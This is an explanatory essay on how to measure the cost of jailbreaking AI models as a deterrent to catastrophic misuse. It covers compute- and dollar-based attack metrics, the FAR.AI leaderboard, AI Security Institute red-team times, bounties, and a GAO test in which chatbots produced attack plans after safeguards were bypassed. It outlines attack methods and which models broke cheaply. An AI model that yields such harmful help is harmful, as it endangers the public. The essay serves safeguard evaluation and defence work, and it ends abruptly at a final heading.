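# How much attack cost is enough to deter catastrophic misuse of AI models

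## What attack cost is and what it has to deter

Attack cost is the computing, money, skilled time and risk of capture it takes to make an AI model give help that its developer has tried to block. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Knowledge that lets such a model explain a virology paper or find a bug in a program could also help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Developers therefore add protections, but skilled testers usually find a way round them. How much that matters depends on the attack cost and on which attackers could meet it. A state weapons programme has far more resources for getting past the same protections than a lone amateur with modest savings.

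### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards they expect a leading AI company to use. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. The company also reports the worst cases to the authorities, pays outsiders who point out weaknesses, and updates the model and the classifiers to fix them.

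A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards exist to block. Some jailbreaks are narrow and work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the jailbreak to turn any question into an input that draws the same answer as unrestricted access would, with trivial effort from the user.

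A universal jailbreak can save an attacker time, even if it takes longer to find than a narrow one. Suppose he needs answers to 50 questions and each narrow jailbreak takes two hours to find. Finding one for each question would take 100 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes 20 hours to find, he spends only those 20 hours, however many questions he has. Under FAR.AI's looser standard for universality, up to a quarter of his questions might still go unanswered, and he would have to spend more time on those.

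Uplift is the increase in a misuser's chance of causing harm that comes from the model's help. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers measure steps towards harm instead. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded (an illustrative figure), about one in three of the AI group would have. Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to produce a working pathogen, so the uplift in actual harm could be much smaller.

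A developer can justify releasing a model on the grounds that it lacks the ability to help with catastrophic misuse. Clymer and colleagues consider a model that tests have shown would help if it had no safeguards. The developer could withhold it, but the same abilities are useful to vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks. Releasing the model with safeguards keeps those uses, but makes safety depend mostly on the safeguards. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues expected safeguards to become "load bearing" soon, and noted that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had already activated a stricter tier of protection for its newest model. By July 2026 FAR.AI was calling safeguards the main barrier between the most dangerous model capabilities and the people who would misuse them.

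Safeguards on AI models have often been broken. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its report. FAR.AI later found none in two of the four models it attacked, but it used a fixed set of automated techniques and takes the result to mean that a universal jailbreak would cost more than roughly $14,000, not that the models are secure. If nearly every safeguard can be broken, it is more useful to compare how much it costs to break each one than to know whether one has been broken.

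### Computing, money and hours

An attacker who uses a program to search for a jailbreak needs computing power. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation an attack uses by counting floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) uses about 2 × N × L operations to read or write L tokens (fragments of words). A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 16 trillion operations to process a text of 1,000 tokens. If a rented chip performs 100 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys 1.8 × 10^17 operations, and processing a million such texts costs about $90. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count operations because the count is the same on any chip, while the dollar cost changes with hardware and rental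 prices.

They chose cost over the more common measure, attack success rate, because success rate can hide differences in how much effort an attack takes. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the blocked help within a fixed budget. In their example, two models are asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

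Money is the natural measure of attack cost when the attacker pays a company for access to its model. FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, and its estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models. As FAR.AI says, these discovery costs do not measure what a finished jailbreak would sell for, and someone who copies one from a public forum may pay almost nothing.

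People who search for jailbreaks by hand measure attack cost in skilled time. This applies especially to red teams, whom developers and governments pay to test the strength of safeguards by trying to break them. In two tests six months apart, the AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system and over 7 hours on a later one. Converting these times to dollars requires assuming a wage. At $100 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $17 and the second at least $700; at $500 an hour, they cost about $83 and at least $3,500. The second cost roughly 40 times as much as the first at any wage, but deterrence depends on whether the dollar cost exceeds an attacker's budget, and that cost changes with the wage. The conversion also assumes that the attacker can hire an expert willing to do the work. An attacker who can't has to do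 it himself, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

### Work factor and cost to break

People judged defences by the resources needed to defeat them long before language models existed. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone's *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* distinguishes unconditional security, where even an adversary with unlimited computing power lacks the information to read a message, from computational security. A cipher is computationally secure if the best known attack needs more computation than the supposed adversary has, "by a comfortable margin". Most of the best-known ciphers in use are only computationally secure. An attacker could in principle try every key, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys of 128 bits, and a billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

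Cryptographers call the minimum work needed to recover a key the work factor. Menezes and colleagues distinguish this from the historical work factor, which is the minimum work using the best methods known at a given time. The historical work factor changes as methods and technology improve, and it is usually the only one of the two that anyone can determine. Every measured jailbreak cost is historical in this sense. The 10-minute result above came from a weakness that was already public, and the same system would presumably have looked stronger before the weakness was published.

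A cryptographer can estimate the work needed to break a cipher from the number of possible keys, before anyone attacks it. Someone attacking an ordinary computer program or a language model has to search for a mistake, and no formula predicts how long that will take. One way to find out is to pay people to search. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) uses this idea to measure software security. It defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Rewards can set upper and lower bounds on this cost. If a tester sells you a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it at that price, so the cost to break was at most $5,000. If you offer $5,000 for every flaw, repair each one that is reported, and reports eventually stop, you can claim a cost to break of at least $5,000.

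To illustrate how to use the number, Schechter says that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that the thief must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak lets an attacker spread the cost across questions, and across people if he shares it.

In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Michael Smith set the desired level of security at the point where an attacker's costs outweigh his benefits. The expected gain from a theft is the probability of success times the loot, minus the probability of conviction times the punishment, a formula derived from Gary Becker's economics of crime. Theft is unprofitable if the total expected gain is less than the cost of finding the vulnerability. They limited the model to thieves, who they assumed would avoid attacks that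 lose money. They observed that terrorists benefit from the damage itself and probably feel they have less to lose if caught.

That caveat matters for catastrophic misuse of AI, because many of the worrying attackers don't want loot. The approach still applies to them, since someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake has a limited amount of money and prefers the cheaper of two ways to get the same thing. But the value of the loot has to be replaced by the value he places on success, which is far harder to estimate than a bank balance. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks, arguing that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost to an attacker. They conclude that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness, which needs a separate defence.

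### When an attacker pays

Three limits decide whether an attacker pays for a particular model's help. Let E be the attack cost on that model, B the attacker's budget, and N the price of his next-best route, meaning the cheapest other way to get the same help, such as a model with weaker safeguards or a human expert. Let Δp be the rise in his chance of success that the help brings, and V the dollar value he puts on success. He pays if

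E < min(B, Δp × V, N).

The first limit is what the attacker has. The second is what the model's help is worth to him, which is often easier to judge in hours. Clymer and colleagues point out that if jailbreaking a model takes more time than its answers would save, experts can see without any calculation that the safeguards work. The third limit is entirely outside the control of this model's developer.

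Suppose an attacker has $30,000, the ceiling Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. The model's help would raise his chance of success by 5 percentage points, and he values success at $10 million, so the help is worth $500,000 to him. He could get equivalent help elsewhere for $5,000. He would pay at most the smallest of these three limits, which is $5,000. Raising the attack cost from $1,000 to $8,000 would therefore deter him from using the model, and raising it further to $50,000 would have no additional effect on him.

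However, the attacker has switched to the other route, which he can afford with $25,000 to spare, so driving an attacker away does not necessarily prevent an attack. The table compares this example with one in which the next-best route costs $100,000.

| Attack cost on this model | Next-best route costs $5,000 | Next-best route costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | He jailbreaks this model | He jailbreaks this model |
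| $8,000 | He gets the help elsewhere | He jailbreaks this model |
| $50,000 | He gets the help elsewhere | He goes without the help |

The attacker goes without help only in the bottom right cell. In general, he goes without it if his cheapest route costs more than he has or more than the help is worth to him. In symbols, min(E, N) must exceed min(B, Δp × V). FAR.AI expects a refused attacker to try several models until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one whose safeguards fail, so it holds that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. A developer's spending on safeguards can still benefit everyone, because its model is one of the alternatives for attackers of every other model, but only as the other routes become expensive too.

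An attacker who goes without the model's help may still attempt the harm alone, with the lower chance of success he had before. In that case, the safeguards have removed only the uplift.

The rule also treats E as a fixed price, which is right when the attacker buys a jailbreak from someone. When he has to find one himself, E is an average, and he might get lucky. Suppose every dollar of searching has the same chance of turning up a jailbreak, regardless of past spending. Then the probability of finding one with a budget B is 1 − e^(−B/E). In the bottom right cell, an attacker who spends $30,000 searching, against an average cost of $50,000, succeeds about 45% of the time. With $500,000 at stake, that gamble is well worth taking. The average cost would have to be about $585,000, nearly twenty times his budget, to hold his chance to 5%. Real searches do not follow this formula exactly, since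 attackers can learn from failures or run out of ideas. But if the average attack cost is only slightly above a budget, a good share of the attackers with that budget will still succeed.

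## Attack cost in compute and money

Most public comparisons of safeguards count tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, lists the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models, but not what the attempt costs. That cost varies enormously, from sending the model a ready-made text and reading the reply to running the model more than a hundred times to choose the next input. An attack success rate omits both the cost of each try and the number of tries an attack took.

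### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues count operations instead of tries. Each step of an attack can involve up to three models: the target, a helper that rewrites the request, and a judge that decides whether the answer is harmful. The cost of a step is the sum of their operations, where N is a model's parameters and L the tokens it processes:

2 × N(target) × L(target) + 2 × N(helper) × L(helper) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge).

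Gradient attacks use far more compute per step. They require access to the target's parameters, and each step adds the equivalent of 131 passes over a short text. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 100-token text, those passes use about 183 trillion operations, compared with 3.5 trillion for generating a 250-token answer with the same model.

To draw a risk-compute curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues attack a set of requests and stop attacking each one once it succeeds. For each number of tries, they plot the share of requests that have succeeded so far against the average number of operations used per request.

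Suppose an attack gets each of two models to answer 40% of requests on the first try, 60% by the second and 80% by the third. A try uses 1 trillion operations on model A and 10 trillion on model B, which is ten times larger. Every request gets a first try, but only 60% need a second and 40% a third, so the average number of operations per request on model A rises from 1 trillion with one try to 1.6 trillion with up to two and 2 trillion with up to three.

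| Tries allowed | Requests answered | Average compute, model A | Average compute, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2 | 60% | 1.6 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 3 | 80% | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |

Both models have an attack success rate of 80% after three tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report compute to 50% success, the lowest average compute at which at least half the requests have succeeded. It is 1.6 trillion operations for model A and 16 trillion for model B. If an attack succeeds on fewer than half the requests within the tries allowed, they record the compute as infinite.

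Their other metric, average efficiency, summarises the whole curve. Their printed formula divides the area under the curve by the largest compute spent. For model A the area is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and dividing by 2 gives 0.29. Model B also gets 0.29, because its area and its compute are both ten times as large. But their results are in success per trillion operations, so they presumably divided by compute a second time. That gives 0.145 for model A and 0.0145 for model B, which restores the tenfold difference. Average efficiency is useful when no attack reaches 50%. On one of their models, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50% in ten tries, but the rewriting attack's average efficiency was seven times as high.

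### What the curves show on small open models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used a gradient attack, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, and one that uses a fixed set of templates. The requests came from two public benchmarks, with 200 in one and 100 in the other. They allowed up to ten tries per request and repeated every run ten times.

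Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20 times for the gradient attack but only 2.8 times for templates. Most of the twentyfold rise occurs because a model with about 15 times the parameters needs about 15 times the operations to process the same text. The success rates are better evidence that the larger model was harder to break. At ten tries, the gradient attack's rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who can choose a method would use templates, so the larger size would make little difference.

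Further training sometimes made a model easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at four stages of its training. After the stage that taught it to imitate example answers, the template attack succeeded on half the requests. Two stages later, the attack succeeded on 90%, and the compute needed to reach 50% success had fallen from 52 trillion operations to 26 trillion. Safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack by 43% and for the template attack by 16%. But the gradient attack, which never succeeded on half the requests against the original model, did so against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

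The compute needed also depended on the kind of harm. On the safety-trained model, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. On the second benchmark, the highest category needed about three times as much as the lowest. Safety training made the template attack more efficient for cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons. A developer who reports only the average compute needed could therefore have strong protection against harassment but weak protection against the most damaging misuse.

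An attacker can also run the compute-heavy search on a small open model and reuse the resulting inputs against other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried the resulting inputs on one with 8 billion. About 15% of the requests succeeded on one benchmark and 6% on the other. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more compute on the small model would not have helped much.

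These results don't carry over to commercial systems such as Claude or ChatGPT. The ten models were small and protected only by their training, with no separate filters and no company watching for suspicious accounts. Attackers also can't run a gradient attack directly on a commercial model, because its parameters are secret. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave closed frontier models to future work. They counted an attack as successful if an automated judge considered one answer harmful, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

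The absolute totals also need caution, because at the text lengths Ehghaghi and colleagues report, a single call to their judge would use about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals they list for whole attacks. Their running times give a more direct idea of the expense. A pass through 200 requests on one chip took about 0.5 to 1 hour for the cheaper attacks and 3 to 10 hours for the gradient attack. At $2 an hour, that is at most 1 cent per request for the cheaper attacks and 3 to 10 cents for the gradient attack. Ten cents per request would not deter anyone seriously planning a mass-casualty attack, so a tenfold difference matters only if the starting price is already substantial.

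### The AI Security Leaderboard

An attacker can't count the operations of a model that runs on a developer's servers, but he knows how much he is charged. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the FAR.AI ranking introduced in the previous section, uses these charges to compare four commercial models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. The team ran the tests in June and July 2026, so newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra are missing.

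They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. Automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. Testing every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so they filtered the candidates in stages. A candidate had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests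 and counted those that worked on at least three quarters as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 if one exists |

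The counts include any candidate that was universal in at least one domain, and the domains differed. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber. It also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but according to the technical report, no candidate was universal for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this test, the two weak models were as hard to break in biology as the two strong ones. This exception matters because a pathogen that spreads could kill far more people than most explosives or chemicals.

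The biology result may be partly due to grading errors. When Timm and colleagues compared the automated graders with human reviewers on 600 answers, the graders rarely flagged a harmless answer as harmful (2.3% of cases), but they missed 23.6% of the harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the harmful answers from every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a jailbreak that works on most biology requests could have failed the test.

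Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting operational help in the five domains. The standard has no dollar threshold. Timm and colleagues consider the right level of security a complex question and set only a floor, which a developer can reach with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. They recommend separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They think Claude and GPT got strong results because of more than a year of work on such layers. Failing the standard is good evidence of neglect, but a model could pass it and still be cheap to break with a method that isn't on the list.

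### How a failed search becomes a price

A failed search gives some information about how rare working jailbreaks are. Suppose 1,000 independent random candidates all fail. If a share p of all candidates worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% at p = 0.003. So with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates work, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At 3 in 1,000, an attacker would test about 333 candidates on average to find one that works, which would cost about $13,000 at $40 per test.

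Timm and colleagues use the same rule to get their bound of $14,200, substituting 3 for the number of universal jailbreaks found when they found none. The bound therefore depends on how much they tested. If they had tested ten times as many candidates and still found none, it would have been about ten times higher, even though the model was the same. The bound is also identical for every model and domain where they found none, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

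The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. Under the simple search model from the previous section, if the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $1,000 would find a universal jailbreak about 7% of the time. One with $30,000, the ceiling for a novice in Clymer and colleagues' model, would succeed about 88% of the time. So even if a model achieves the leaderboard's best possible result, a novice with FAR.AI's tools might still be able to afford the search.

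### Counting the cost of one jailbreak

For the models that did break, total spending per jailbreak found was $58 and $278. A laboratory keeps searching after its first success, but an attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what such an attacker would spend. They assume he tries candidate jailbreaks in random order, testing each on 8 requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, he tests it on more requests, up to 103 in total. He stops at the first candidate that proves universal.

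The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

Suppose each request costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the quick screen, and 1 in 100 is universal. The average candidate then takes 8 requests for the screen plus 0.05 × 95 for the remaining tests, which is 12.75 requests, or about 26 cents. The attacker tries about 100 candidates to find a universal one and spends about $26. Without the screen, sending all 103 requests for every candidate would cost him $206.

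Timm and colleagues then adjust for near-duplicates, because they consider a model with ten different weaknesses more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness. They measure the similarity of two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. For n equally reliable jailbreaks with an average similarity of s, they multiply the cost by 1 + (n − 1)s. In the example, the cost stays at $26 if the ten jailbreaks are completely different, rises to about $140 if each pair shares half its blocks, and rises to $255 if all ten are identical.

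This adjustment is hard to justify for the attacker they describe. If he draws candidates at random and 10 in 1,000 work, he needs about 100 draws whether or not the ten resemble one another. Similarity matters because a developer could fix ten variants of one idea with a single patch, and because an attacker with different building blocks might not have that idea at all. For someone who uses FAR.AI's pool today, the adjusted figures are probably too high.

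The price varies a lot by method. The single-attacker estimates below are medians over the five domains, while the average spending covers all domains together.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found |
| One attacker, with a quick screen | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| One attacker, no screen | $925 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |

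The order of the models is the same in every row, and it also held when Timm and colleagues varied the other settings. The size of the gap is less certain. FAR.AI claims that costs differ more than a hundredfold, but it compares $58 from one method with $14,200 from another. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the strong models is at least 87-fold with the quick screen and at least 15-fold without it. The true gap could be much larger, because nobody knows how far above $14,200 the cost of attacking the strong models is. Under a policy with a $500 threshold, for example, whether Grok 4.5 passed would depend on which row the regulator used.

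### What the dollar figures leave out

These figures count only what developers charge for access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which covers an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes the cost as API credits, which pay for requests sent to a model through its programming interface. The figures leave out the labor of the people at FAR.AI who collected the building blocks, wrote the test requests and built the graders. At $100 an hour, one eight-hour day of skilled work would cost $800, almost fourteen times the $58 for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues accept that for attackers without their tools, the figures are useful only for comparing how hard models are to break, not for estimating what breaking one would cost.

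Skill also reduces spending on model access. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An expert might therefore need to test only one or two candidates, while a random search needs dozens. The main expense would then be the expert's time, which can be considerable on better-protected models. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the work has become much harder even for skilled testers. The estimate also ignores a problem for amateurs. FAR.AI's graders knew what a harmful answer should contain, but someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a working jailbreak from one that produces confident nonsense.

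The formula also omits account bans. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. An ordinary customer who did this might be banned long before finding anything, and would then have to pay for new accounts and risk drawing attention. Bans would raise the cost of an attack by an amount that depends on how closely each developer monitors its users.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, does not measure attack cost in dollars in its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that raters score how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, each from 0 to 3. They also score how much it adds to what an attacker could already do by other means. Such a scale can account for labour and skill, which the price of access leaves out,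 but its scores can't be compared with an attacker's budget.

The most serious omission is adaptive attacks, since FAR.AI used only attacks that stay the same whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive searches can work better against the strongest safeguards, at a much higher cost, and leave them to later editions. Automated search has already beaten a defence that held through thousands of hours of human attempts. The bound of $14,200 therefore applies only to fixed attacks from FAR.AI's collection, and an attacker who adapts might pay more or less.

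Tests by Cisco, which sells security products, suggest that adaptation can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% when the attacker could keep adjusting over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. The effect varied across the 15 commercial models in the study. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, while all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted conversations better than single prompts. These figures don't include the price of an attack or measure universal jailbreaks. But if rankings can change this much when attackers adapt, the order of models on FAR.AI's leaderboard might also change in a test that included adaptive attacks.

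## Attack cost in expert time

FAR.AI's toolkit sends the same texts regardless of how the model replies, but a skilled person reads each refusal and changes approach. The simplest measure of that person's effort is the time from the start of the attack to the first jailbreak that meets a set standard. Published times range from ten minutes to more than seven hours, depending on the attacker, their access, and the standard used.

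### How red teams count hours

The attackers at the AI Security Institute are specialists who work on jailbreaks every day, usually with the developer. Xander Davies, a member of the team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that they attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters on requests and answers), reported what they found and helped fix it. Working with the developer may let them keep attacking long after an ordinary customer would have lost their account.

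The Institute measures how long an expert takes to develop a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden information with roughly the accuracy of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The time to get one harmful answer would often be much shorter.

Attack cost measured in expert hours leaves out the time spent using the jailbreak. If an expert finds a jailbreak in 7 hours and a misuser then needs 200 answers that take 5 minutes each, the misuser spends almost 17 more hours, but the recorded attack cost is still 7 hours. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's research suggests that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeatedly questioning an AI system. A narrow jailbreak would be of little use in such a project.

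The hours also don't account for the testers' experience. By the time of his December 2025 talk, Davies's team had been attacking models for two years. He says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever developers improved their defences. A rise in the team's hours therefore probably understates how much the safeguards improved, because the same team a year earlier would have needed more hours to break the newer system.

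### The Institute's times

In the Institute's two tests of biological misuse, breaking the first system took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Between the two releases, several companies added real-time monitoring and new safety training, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

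Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". If each figure comes from one search, and every hour of searching has the same chance of success, then a search that ends after 7 hours is consistent with a true average anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time, so the newer system was very probably harder. But the true ratio of average search times could be anything from just over 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new kind of attack is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold increase in search time.

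The times also vary between systems of the same age, as Davies's comparisons show.

| Comparison | Longer time | Shorter time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 10 minutes | 40 |
| One model, biological misuse against other harmful requests | 5 hours | 10 minutes | 30 |
| Recent models from two providers | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |

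Attack cost differs between domains because companies build extra safeguards for only a narrow set of requests. The Institute adds that a domain with few harmless uses is easier to defend, since a strict filter there blocks fewer legitimate users. Even within guarded domains, some systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, so the attack cost for those requests was zero.

The gap between providers mostly reflects how much each has invested in its defences. The Institute used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

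Attack cost also depends on the attacker's access to the model. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who holds the parameters can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair that copy afterwards. The Institute warns that some services on closed models, such as fine-tuning, can also create new weaknesses.

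The 7-hour figure applies to one of the most heavily defended domains on one of the best-defended systems. For a different crime or another company's model, an expert might have been able to break the defences in half an hour or less.

### What a prize reveals

Bounties are another way to measure attack cost. The developer offers money for a jailbreak, and outsiders decide how long to spend looking for one. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has held several such competitions in biology, and that the latest offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biosafety safeguards.

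By Schechter's reasoning, a winning entry would put the cost to break at $50,000 or less, assuming the winner would sell to a criminal for the same price. Many researchers who would take $50,000 from OpenAI would refuse a much larger sum from someone planning an attack with a pathogen, and those willing to sell would still want to be paid for the risk of prison.

The size of a prize also doesn't reflect the unpaid work of everyone who lost. If 50 people each spend 40 hours competing for a $50,000 prize and one wins, then at $100 an hour the winner's work is worth $4,000 and all the entrants' work is worth $200,000. An attacker who knew in advance whom to hire might pay about $4,000, while one who had to hire people at random and pay for their failures might pay about $200,000. OpenAI set the prize before anyone started work, and it matches neither figure.

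An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret. If the same 50 people had all failed, the rule of three from the previous section would put the average search at 667 hours or more, with 95% confidence, or about $67,000 at $100 an hour. The organiser can only calculate this if it counts the entrants' hours, and the result applies only to people like the entrants. The best jailbreakers may have been busy or unwilling to risk working unpaid. They may also have found a jailbreak and kept it secret because it was worth more to them than the prize. Salaried red teams avoid part of this problem because they are paid even when they find nothing.

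### The GAO's covert test

Both bounties and the Institute's tests involve people who are good at breaking models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to what a customer could do. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked four chatbots to help plan attacks, without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes the results.

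The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most widely used chatbots. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. GAO does not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

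GAO then checked the plans with experts and on site. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, a bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate. The grid plans were less reliable. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that investigators found misplaced roads on one map and, at another site, high walls that would have hidden the target.

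MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators used outside sources and their own experience, as well as the chatbots, to assemble the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from which source.

GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The test did not measure that saving, because nobody tried to write the same plans with only a search engine. Anthropic objected that GAO could not measure uplift without such a comparison. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The test is therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed, but only weak evidence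 of how much that would help an attacker.

A refusal takes up little of an attacker's time. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh describes a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. About a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and the rest attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. By that count the safeguards worked most of the time, but the investigators still got what they wanted. Each refusal delayed them by perhaps a minute or two. A high refusal rate only slows attackers much if refusals lead to a ban, and IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

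All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. OpenAI resubmitted the requests behind 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. No outsider has checked this result. Even if it is correct, it shows only that the old wording works less well, because investigators in the original test could rephrase a refused request and the replay did not include that step.

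### Why the times disagree

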